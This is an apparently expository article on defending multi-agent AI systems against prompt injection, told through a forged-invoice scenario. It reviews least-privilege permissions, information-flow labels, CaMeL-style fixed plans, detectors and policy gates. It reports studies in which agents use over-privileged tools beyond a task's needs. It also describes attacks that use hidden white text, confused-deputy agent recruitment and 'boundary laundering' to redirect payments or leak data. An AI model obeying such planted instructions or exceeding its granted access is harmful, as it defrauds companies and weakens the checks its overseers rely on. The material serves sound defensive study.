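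An agent can also cause a change it isn't allowed to make by passing a request to an agent that is. The intake agent can't edit the supplier file, but instructions hidden in white text on a forged invoice can make it pass on a request that reaches the records agent, which can edit the file. The database makes the change because the records agent's login is valid. Surapani and colleagues describe almost the same attack, in which a task to summarize invoices leads to an unauthorized payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent launches a new agent to do what it isn't allowed to do itself. To prevent these attacks, each request has to carry its own limited permissions, and the database has to check those instead of the records agent's general rights. Any new agent has to inherit its creator's limits.

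Naming the user in the token is not enough if the agents still get all of that user's rights. Research by the security company AppOmni, which The Hacker News (2025) reported that November, showed that text planted in a record could lead a harmless agent in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product for businesses, to recruit more powerful agents for a malicious task. Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever started the interaction unless the company configures them otherwise. ServiceNow confirmed that the behavior was intended, and the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of agent products, classes the finding as risk research, not as an incident. Several settings prevent or limit the problem:

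- Set tools that change records or send email to "supervised", so that a person confirms each use.
- Leave the override property for tool execution at its default of "false". If it is "true", an agent with one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously.
- Put agents in separate teams by task. By default, Now Assist groups agents that share a channel into one team, and agents can only recruit others in their team.
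- Turn off "discoverable" for agents that no other agent needs to call. Publishing an agent turns this on by default.

Separate teams limit which tools an agent can reach, although an injected instruction can still misdirect it. Supervision suits only rare actions, such as changing bank details.

### Rows, columns and client teams

Permission to "read the supplier database" is too broad for checking one invoice. Row-level security makes the database return only certain records. For the £18,400 invoice, the database would take the supplier's number from the token and filter every query by it, so the records agent would get only that supplier's row even if it asked for all 3,000. The model cannot remove this filter because the database applies it separately from the query the model writes. Column-level restrictions hide fields, such as the supplier's payment history. The company could also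 replace the bank-account field with a function that takes the account number on the invoice and returns only "match" or "no match".

FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends a separate database role for each type of agent, with limits on the queries it can run. These roles alone would give an agent the same access to every invoice, so limiting it to one supplier's invoices has to be based on its task.

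Banks also have cases where a person or agent may read either of two files but not both. For example, one team might advise a steel company on a takeover while another advises its main competitor. David Brewer and Michael Nash turned the banks' rule for such cases into a formal model in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). The model groups competing clients into conflict classes. A person or agent may read a client's file unless they have already read the file of another client in the same class. An agent that has read the first steel company's file may still read an airline's file, but not the second steel company's.

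The model's second rule restricts writing, because information can cross the barrier indirectly. An agent that had read both the steel company's and the airline's files could copy the steel company's plans into the airline's file, where an agent working for the rival steel company might read them. The rule therefore forbids an agent from writing to one client's file after it has read confidential information about another client. An agent that has read two clients' files can't write to either, so a single agent can't easily serve the whole bank. It is simpler to run a separate copy of the agent for each client.

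The information barrier depends on an accurate record of what each agent has read. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that a session keep a permanent record of the kinds of access it has had, including access that has expired, and that sub-agents inherit this record. The session ends only when the system discards everything in the agent's context. To support the barrier, the record would have to name the clients and cover messages and shared notes as well as files. Further controls are needed to track data after an agent has read it.

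Software outside the model, rather than the model itself, should enforce the barrier between clients. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark set in a fictional consulting firm, counts any request that crosses from one client engagement to another as a clear violation. Its results support using such software for every refusal that a program can check.

### Separate duties, runtimes and memory

The permissions in the table separate proposing a payment from ordering one. Neither the planning agent nor the payment agent should be able to edit the supplier file, because every later payment depends on it. *Preparing for agentic AI*, AWS's guidance for financial firms, recommends separating agents' duties and using maker-checker verification, in which one party prepares a transaction and another confirms it.

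Limiting each agent's access works only if the programs running the agents are also isolated from each other. If all four agents run in one process, a flaw in the intake agent's PDF reader could expose the payment agent's bank credential. FINOS recommends running each type of agent in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules, or in its own virtual machine when the risk is higher. It also recommends separate credentials, memory, temporary files and encryption keys, and a table of which agents may message which. Four agents have twelve possible one-way links, but the invoice system needs only the six to and from the planning agent.

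Access to the shared notes also needs tightening, since all four agents can read them. The company could keep separate notes for each invoice, limit read access to the agents that need it, and delete the notes when the case closes. FINOS warns that isolation can slow a system down and makes it harder to run.

Two agents that use the same model make a weak pair of checks, even with separate permissions and runtimes. Suppose the model misses 2% of forged invoices. If the two agents' misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.04% of forgeries. But two copies of one model reading the same text may be fooled by nearly the same forgeries, so the combined rate could stay close to 2%. Giving the second agent a different prompt may help somewhat, and using a different company's model may help more, but neither guarantees independent mistakes. Mixing models can also lead to more unauthorized actions.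 When Xu and colleagues put a strong lead agent in charge of weaker ones, unauthorized actions occurred in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% when all the agents used the strong model.

Giving the checker different evidence from the first agent matters more than using a different model. A second agent that reads only the first agent's summary cannot detect what the summary left out. Ordinary code can check the account number against the supplier file, which is separate evidence, and it never reads the white text hidden in a document.

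### Fixed roles or permissions for each task

Fixed roles are easier to manage. Each of the four agents gets one set of permissions, which someone reviews when the agent's job changes. But each agent then always holds permissions it rarely needs, and agents do use excess permissions when they have them.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose tools with more power than a task needs. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offered six tools that could all complete the task, three with ordinary permissions and three with more power than necessary. The ordinary tools could fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Six of the eleven models used an overpowered tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, mostly after failures. It chose an overpowered tool first in 5 scenarios,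 after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. An agent with a spare administrator tool could therefore be more likely to use it during an outage in the invoice system.

Warning agents about overpowered tools helps, but does not reliably stop them from using those tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with how much power it had. The labels reduced premature use of overpowered tools by up to 19.3 points, but on most models they mainly delayed that use until the agent had tried every ordinary tool once. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better. In its best result, one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, completed 51.1% of scenarios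 without an overpowered tool, up from 18.8%, but still used one in 39.3%. These are not the newest models, and the tools were simulated, but an agent that has no access to an overpowered tool cannot use it, however it reacts to a failure.

Granting permissions by task removes far more unneeded access than granting them by role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared the two on 100 test tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 types of permission. The baseline gave every agent all 15. Fixed departmental roles removed 27.9% of that access, weighted by risk. Adding a small language model that read each task's description and predicted the permissions it needed raised the figure to 84.4%.

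However, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% reduction in risk also overstates the method's benefit, because it includes those lost permissions. Before the test, Noyan had set a standard for practical use that included failing fewer than 10% of tasks this way, and no configuration met the standard. If 23% of the company's 4,000 daily invoices got stuck, people would have to handle 920 invoices a day, which would take about 31 hours at two minutes each.

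Invoices are much more alike than Noyan's tasks, so the company can avoid most of this overhead by writing one template that lists the access a normal invoice needs and having ordinary code fill in the supplier, order number, account and amount. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who influences the task description can get the predicting model to grant too much access, and the template avoids this weakness too. The code should take the supplier's account from the supplier file, not from the invoice. Unusual cases, such as a refund in a foreign currency, would go to a person or have their own template.

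There is less evidence on how much task-specific permissions help against attacks in banking tasks. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad and task-specific permissions for one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on three banking tasks and three calendar tasks. The attack success rate was 58.3 percentage points higher with broad permissions in one experimental design and 33.3 points higher in another. The test was too small to show whether the narrower permissions reduced useful work, and in one banking task the model never reached the injected text.

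Software can issue the 16,000 tokens a day needed to give each agent one per invoice, and Muruaga's system took at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of its authorization checks on an idle machine. Most of the administrative burden is the time people spend maintaining the templates and handling refused requests. Asking a person to click "allow" each time is a poor way to handle them, since one vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests (cited by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa). Their elastic-privilege proposal would let an agent borrow extra permissions for a limited time, up to a ceiling its owner has set, and count them against a budget. They have not yet tested the idea.

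Agents shouldn't write their own permission lists either. Earlier studies reviewed in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) found that coding agents often leave out permissions they need and include ones they don't, and that models tend to give sub-agents too much access. *Aletheia* (2026) finds unnecessary permissions more reliably by running a coding agent's task with all the requested permissions, then running it again without one of them to see whether the result still passes its tests. The company could do the same with a few hundred old invoices in a test copy of the system. If every invoice still goes through without the records agent's editing right, the company can probably remove that right, although a sample of ordinary invoices may miss a permission that the agent needs once a year.

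The order in which the company removes permissions can affect the result, because a task may have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this for 29.8–33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and for 3.2% of tasks in Google's interface. The competing sets always allowed different operations. Microsoft's scale of permission levels gave the same level to a grant that reached 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request data or an action) and one that reached 11. When two sets would both get the invoice paid, the company has to compare what else each would let the agent do.

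## Keeping untrusted text and confidential data apart

An agent can misuse even the minimum permissions its job requires. Suppose the company also gives the planning agent a tool for replying to suppliers who ask when a payment will arrive. For each question, the agent may read the email and the supplier's record, and send one reply. A criminal writes from an address that looks like the cardboard supplier's, asks about the £18,400 invoice, and adds white text telling the agent to include the supplier's bank details and last twelve payments. If the model follows the instruction, the criminal learns enough to forge a convincing invoice. No access rule stops this, because the agent was allowed to read the record and send the reply. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on one of the designs described below, raises the same objection to sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs).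 If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still get confidential data out in a plausible message.

Access rights control what an agent can read, but not where the data goes next or what it influences. The word "verified" in the intake agent's message is harmless until it affects a payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from "influence, not content alone". Information-flow control deals with both disclosure and influence by attaching labels to each piece of data, copying them to anything made from that data, and checking them before an agent uses a tool. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976.

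### How the labels work

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives every value two labels. The integrity label is U (untrusted) if an outsider could have written or altered the value, and T (trusted) otherwise. The confidentiality label lists who may read the value.

A new value is untrusted (U) if any of its inputs is untrusted, and trusted (T) otherwise. Only those who may read every input may read the new value. If z is made from x and y, its label is ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where ⊔ ("join") combines labels by these two rules. For example, T ⊔ U = U, and for sets of permitted readers, {finance, bank} ⊔ {finance, supplier} = {finance}. A language model's output gets the join of the labels of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the output.

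Two rules, written in ordinary code, then check the labels before each tool call:

- An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision and the values it passes to the tool are all trusted.
- An agent may send data out only if every recipient is on that data's list of permitted readers.

The second rule stops the leak to the fake supplier because the reply draws on the real supplier's record, and the criminal's address is not on that record's list of permitted readers. A reply to a question from the real supplier would be allowed, even though the agent had read an untrusted email, because the supplier may read its own record.

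Now suppose the cardboard supplier's invoice arrives with altered bank details and white text saying that the company has verified them.

| Value | Source | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number and amount | Manager's request, purchasing system | T | Finance, bank, supplier |
| Account on file | Supplier file | T | Finance, bank, supplier |
| Company's account balance | The bank | T | Finance, bank |
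| Amount and new account on the invoice | Supplier's PDF | U | Finance, bank, supplier |
| "Verified" | White text, repeated by the intake agent | U | Finance, bank, supplier |
| Proposal to pay the new account | Planning agent, after reading all of these | U | Finance, bank |

The bank is authorized to read the proposal, so the second rule allows the payment agent to send it. The first rule still blocks the payment because the proposal is untrusted, whether or not the planning agent relied on the word "verified".

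The first rule would also block a genuine invoice. The planning agent reads a supplier's PDF in both cases, so everything it writes afterwards is U, including a proposal to pay the account on file. To pay anyone, the system has to keep the supplier's text away from the model that decides what to do.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this by writing the whole plan before any model reads the invoice. The design extends an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, using one model with tools and another without. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the new version, which works in five steps:

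1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from a document, the interpreter passes the document to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return values, such as an amount.
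4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and copies the tags to anything the program computes from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the company's rule for that tool. If the call breaks the rule, the interpreter refuses it or asks a person.

For the cardboard invoice, the program might look like this:

```
order   = look_up_order("7731")
invoice = read_invoice("4471.pdf")
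claimed = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", invoice)
if claimed.amount == order.amount and claimed.account == order.supplier_account:
    submit_payment(order.supplier_account, order.amount)
```

The manager's request includes the order number, 7731, so the program starts from a trusted value. If the program took the order number from the invoice instead, the lookup result would be untrusted, because the invoice's author would have chosen the order.

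The quarantined model may well be misled by the white text, but it can only return an amount and an account number. The new account doesn't match the one on file, so the program makes no payment. Willison's original design lacked steps 4 and 5, and would have failed if the privileged model had written a program that paid `claimed.account`. In CaMeL, the tags on that value show that it came from the PDF, so the payment tool's rule blocks the call.

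The invoice still influences whether the payment happens. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* An outsider's data can select a path already in the program but can't add a new one. If the company's rule also covers this influence, somebody has to decide in advance that the result of the match is safe to act on.

### FIDES: tracking labels during planning

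A fixed plan suits routine invoices better than tasks whose steps depend on what a document says. A supplier's email might contain an invoice, a complaint or a request for a statement, and the agent has to identify which before choosing what to do. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time, as agents usually do, and tracks the label of the model's context throughout.

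When a tool returns a value with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the content without showing it to the model. If the next step depends on the content, the model can reveal the variable, but this makes its context untrusted, and the rules then block consequential actions. It can instead have a quarantined model answer a question about the content in a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list.

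FIDES can include an answer's format in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so a company could let it influence a payment while barring free text from doing so. Choosing one of 3,000 suppliers carries up to 11.6 bits (log₂ 3,000). Restricting the format limits how much information an attacker can pass through the answer, but not how much harm follows, since a single "yes" can release £18,400. Costa and colleagues left fixed answer formats out of their main evaluation, so their results don't show how well this feature works.

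### What the designs achieved on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. It has 97 ordinary tasks, with an attacker's instructions planted in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. It measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how often it completes the user's task. The banking part combines 16 tasks with nine attacker goals, for 144 combinations.

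With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks across all four settings against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. The test favoured FIDES because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to guess which fields attackers will use.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) also report banking results in *The LLMbda Calculus*, where they reran CaMeL and compared it with Randori, their own successor to it. Randori's planning model also writes a program before it reads any untrusted data. The program can include endorsements, which are explicit decisions to treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. The first three rows below come from Costa and colleagues and the last three from Garby and colleagues.

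| System | Model | Successful banking attacks | Banking tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | GPT-4o | 48 | 98.8% |
| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | GPT-4o | 0 | 37.5% |
| FIDES with rules | GPT-4o | 0 | 52.5% |
| CaMeL without rules | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 runs | 66.7% |
| CaMeL with rules | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 runs | 37.5% |
| Randori with rules | GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 runs | 75.0% |

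Hiding untrusted text lets an agent complete some tasks that labels alone would block, but FIDES still completed only about half of the banking tasks. In seven of the 16, the right steps depend on what the agent reads, and many involve reading a file and following its instructions. Randori could endorse such files, but that explains only part of its lead over CaMeL with rules. Without endorsement, its completion rate fell from 75.0% to 62.5% on the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% on MiMo-v2.5. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, which may have helped it complete more tasks. The gap between Randori and CaMeL without rules is within the margin of error, since each ran the same 16 tasks only three times.

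CaMeL's rules also reduce task completion outside banking. In a test reported in *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL completed 38.0% of all AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1, compared with 82.7% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. Both papers present rival systems and adapted CaMeL to their own test software, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the statement in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance".

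Labels account for only part of the security scores. In 97 of the 144 banking combinations, the attack needs a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan written for the user's task, so writing the plan first defeats nearly all of these attacks even without labels. Only the other 47 test the labels. A payment system faces many attacks of this second kind because its normal plans already include a payment.

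Of the other successors, *CaMeLoT* (2026) verifies a plan before running it, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends fixed plans to agents that operate a computer through screenshots.

### Trained resistance and injection detectors

The alternatives are to train the model to ignore injected instructions, or to have a second model look for them in incoming text. Both leave the agent free to plan as it likes. Hempel and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo with the same agent model, GPT-4.1:

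| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Marking untrusted text as data | 49.2% | 81.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| Injection detector | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Progent (rules on tool calls, written by a model for each task) | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

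The detector reduced task completion about as much as CaMeL did and stopped fewer attacks. Progent's result probably depends on who writes its rules. When Muruaga tested it with manually written rules and Claude Sonnet 4.6, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks under attack.

Kairos combines labels with a model's judgement. It runs outside the agent and releases actions that rest on trusted values. It holds doubtful actions while the agent keeps working, and a second model then decides whether to release them. This preserves almost all of the agent's usefulness, but an attacker can try to manipulate the second model. On a benchmark where the attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, 15.4% against a detector, and 52.4% against an undefended agent.

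Newer models resist prompt injection far better than GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. With no added defence, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5, according to The Decoder. In OpenAI's tests of its three GPT-5.6 models, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded at average rates of 2.94% to 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

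These figures are a fair challenge to CaMeL, since a company might not want to give up half its completed tasks to stop attacks that almost never work. One answer is that the rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that rate for Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking switched on, and 0.5% once Anthropic added its safeguards. Even a score of zero may not carry over to another test. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a hardened prompt that let no attacks through in the paper's own test environment, but let 1.9% through on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

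### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker can send many malicious invoices and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. The formula overestimates because attempts aren't independent, since some targets resist every version of an attack while others fail quickly.

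Safeguards can slow the rise in prompt injection success over repeated attempts, but they don't stop it. VentureBeat reports that in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

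For Opus 5, the formula would turn a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts into 49% within 500. That estimate is probably too high, but 500 forged invoices spread over a month would be only about 0.6% of the company's invoice volume. The criminal can also send the same PDF to hundreds of other companies and learn which wording works from the payments that arrive.

Averages over known attacks are also a poor guide to how well a defence will withstand an attack designed specifically for it. In September, Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the mode Anthropic relies on to protect users of its coding agent. Rehberger reported that the attack worked about 80% of the time with Opus 5. Earlier in the year, about 6,000 attempts to break into an assistant running on Opus 4.6 had all failed. Willison (2026) took this as a sign that training helps,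 but still advised against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Most supplier payments are irreversible once the money has been transferred onward.

A label rule treats the 500th forged invoice the same as the first, so a gap in the rule lets every attempt through. Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL. For instance, it updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so a program can reveal whether a balance is above some threshold by leaving a variable unchanged. To rule out such errors in Randori, they wrote computer-checked proofs about its interpreter. The proofs don't protect against a company mislabeling a source.

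Training and labels work best together. Labels can keep a forged account number out of a payment, but they can't stop the quarantined model from writing a misleading summary. Training the model to resist injections makes such a summary less likely.

### When labels spread too far

The main practical complaint about labels is that they only get stricter. After a few steps, almost everything in a busy agent's context is labelled untrusted and readable by almost no one. FIDES delays this by hiding text in variables, and starting a fresh context for each invoice also delays it.

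*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison understates the benefit of labels. It compares an agent that works under strict rules without human help with an unprotected agent that also works alone. In practice, a careful company would require the unprotected agent to ask a person before every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent under that requirement completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone. Adding labels raised the share to 35.5%, and FIDES raised it to 50.1%.

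Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It builds on FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and rules, so that the model can look for a plan that complies. The model must also justify revealing a hidden variable before revealing it. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 human interventions across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

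This is a good argument for a company that doesn't want to approve 4,000 payments by hand. But as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge, it applies only to approvals that guard against attack. If the intake agent misreads a number on a blurry scan, for example, correct labels won't fix the error.

### Decisions that labels can't make

Some tasks require a person to relax a label, either by endorsing an untrusted value, which makes it trusted, or by declassifying a confidential one, which lets more people read it. Prudentia can prompt a person to endorse a whole document before the planning model reads it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but the person needs to read the email carefully.

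Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar shortcut for declassification because whether to release private information depends on who will receive it and why. For example, only the deal team may read the law firm's bill for the secret takeover, but the bank needs a payment reference. A general rule that invoice numbers may go to the bank would reveal the target company's name if the law firm included it in the invoice number. It is safer for someone on the deal team to approve each of these payments, and there should be few of them.

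Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them current. In a passage Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper warns about this burden and about users who get so many approval requests that they agree to everything.

The hardest case is a task that tells the agent to do what a document says. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's creators met the same case and excluded it from the attacks they meant to stop. With labels, the system can only trust the file or refuse the task.

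An invoice is such a document because it specifies whom the company should pay and how much. The program for order 7731 avoids the problem by taking the payee and amount from the company's own records and using the invoice only for comparison. It can't pay a supplier that isn't on file, so new suppliers and changed accounts need separate checks on the payee.

### When agents summarize for one another

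Labels can also disappear when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL without additional rules. The user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained an injected instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinating and database agents both handled the records as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request, including the injected instruction, as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

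They call this boundary laundering and argue that it extends beyond one example. They consider hierarchies in which any agent can receive a request to use one tool's result in a call to another tool or agent. They prove that if such a system has more than one agent and at least one untrusted source, some request will let untrusted data change an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure on its own. Summaries make the problem easy to miss because another agent has rephrased the untrusted text.

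The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into two parts. The first is an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output. The second part holds data in variables, which keep their labels and which the privileged model never reads. For example, the planning agent might send the records agent the instruction "compare this account with the one on file" and put the account number in a variable. Any white text that came with the number would also stay in the variable.

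On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The improvement from 0.2% to 0% is small, but every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL defences had used the boundary between agents, and an attacker who knew about that gap would target it.

Most of the loss in task completion comes from CaMeL itself. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models seem to be better at writing programs for data they can't see, so these losses may keep shrinking as models improve.

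Multi-CaMeL covers direct requests and replies, but the four agents in the invoice system also share notes. Kairos has a rule for stored data that would suit these notes. Anything an agent writes inherits the combined labels of everything the agent has read. The company would have to store those labels with each note and restore them whenever an agent reads the note. If a note has lost its labels, the safe default is to treat it as untrusted and keep it inside the finance department.

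## Checking each action before it takes effect

Even when every label is correct, an agent can make a bad payment using trustworthy data. The planning agent might propose paying £184,000 for an £18,400 order, or paying for the same order twice. The system therefore still has to check the payment itself just before sending the money.

A policy gate is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses each action before it takes effect. Every call that changes something has to pass through the gate, and agents must have no way around it. In the invoice system, the gate should therefore hold the bank credential, while the payment agent holds only a token for submitting requests to the gate. No agent should be able to edit the gate's code, its settings or the records it consults.

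### The gate for one payment

The gate checks who is requesting the payment, whether they have authority for it, who will receive it, how much it is, what it is for, and whether the company's records still support it.

```
function pay(request, token):
    lock(request.order_number)      # one request per order at a time
    order    = purchasing.find(request.order_number)
    supplier = supplier_file.find(order.supplier)
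    owed     = order.value_delivered - order.value_paid

    # actor
    if token.agent != "payment agent":                refuse
    # authority
    if token.expired or token.order != order.number
       or request.amount > token.limit:               refuse
    # payee
    if request.account != supplier.account:           refuse
    # amount
    if request.amount <= 0 or request.amount > owed:  refuse
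    # purpose
    if order.category not in trading_account.uses:    refuse
    # current state
    if order.cancelled or supplier.on_hold
       or trading_account.balance < request.amount:   refuse

    if needs_person(request) and not approved(request):
        hold for review

    order.value_paid += request.amount
    bank.submit(supplier.account, request.amount)
```

"Refuse" ends the function and returns a reason to the agent. If the code crashes or can't reach a database, no payment goes out.

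The gate takes every value except the request itself from the company's own records. The forged invoice with the new bank account fails the payee check, no matter how many agents have called it verified. The blurry scan fails too, because the gate doesn't use the invoice number that the intake agent misread. It finds that the company has received £18,400 of cardboard and already paid £18,400 for it, so nothing is owed.

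The gate updates the records before it contacts the bank. If it contacted the bank first, it could find £18,400 owing for each of two requests that arrived together. The lock makes the second request wait until the gate has recorded the first, which brings the amount owed to zero.

Purpose is the hardest of the six to express in code. The gate can allow the trading account to pay for packaging and block it from paying salaries, but it can't determine whether the company needs the packaging. Actions other than payments need their own checks. For example, a person should always approve a change to a supplier's bank details before it takes effect. A gate that checks payments one at a time also needs cumulative caps, because many payments that each pass the check can add up to an unacceptable loss.

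### Why a rule in the prompt is weaker

Writing the same rules into the agents' instructions would take less work, but the model would then have to apply every relevant rule before every call, and the tool would carry out the call even if the model missed one. A bank's payment interface, for example, generally accepts any properly formed order that the account can fund.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured how such rules fail. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. Some of the tools carry out calls that the policy forbids. For instance, the cancellation tool may check that a booking exists but not that its fare allows cancellation. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left wrong data in the airline's database without any tool reporting an error, so an operator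 reading the transcript would have thought the task was complete.

They then put four gates in front of the tools. Each gate was a short function that didn't call a model. It took the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returned "allow" or "reject" with a reason.

| Measure | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, GPT-4o mini (250 runs) | 29.6% | 42.0% |
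| Repeat with new random seeds (750 runs) | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Runs on the 26 tasks where a gate refused a call | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| Runs on the other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Chance of succeeding five times out of five | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| Successful runs, GPT-5.2 (250 runs) | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Security controls usually reduce the amount of useful work an agent completes, as CaMeL's rules did, but these gates increased it. The forbidden call would often have ruined the task, and blocking it gave the agent another chance. On the 24 tasks where no gate blocked a call, the gain is within the margin of error, as expected if the gates caused the improvement.

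In one task, which is similar to the forged invoice, the customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while no set-up without them did so in more than 1 of 16. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. It might have for other tasks, but here the agent's problem was false information, which repeating the rule doesn't correct.

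The gates varied widely in quality. The cancellation gate made 161 refusals, all correct, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Of the baggage gate's 42 refusals, 40 blocked a call that the task required. If a gate with the same error rate refused 1% of the company's 4,000 daily payments, it would block 40 payments a day, about 38 of them to suppliers who were owed the money. A new gate should probably spend its first few weeks only recording what it would have refused, while people continue to check the payments.

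The result is limited because it comes from one simulated airline, and the researchers used the same tasks to develop and test the gates. The GPT-5.2 result was not repeated, and its margin of error runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Newer models probably break fewer rules. The gates also let actions through when their code crashed, which is tolerable in a benchmark but a poor choice for payments.

Gates did not improve the success rate in the benchmark's retail part, where the tools already refuse forbidden calls. The rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which is within the margin of error, and a bug in one gate explains much of the drop. If the company writes its own tool for editing the supplier file, it can put the rules inside the tool. It can't add rules to the bank's interface, so it needs a gate to check each call before it reaches the bank.

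### Rules that never reach the model

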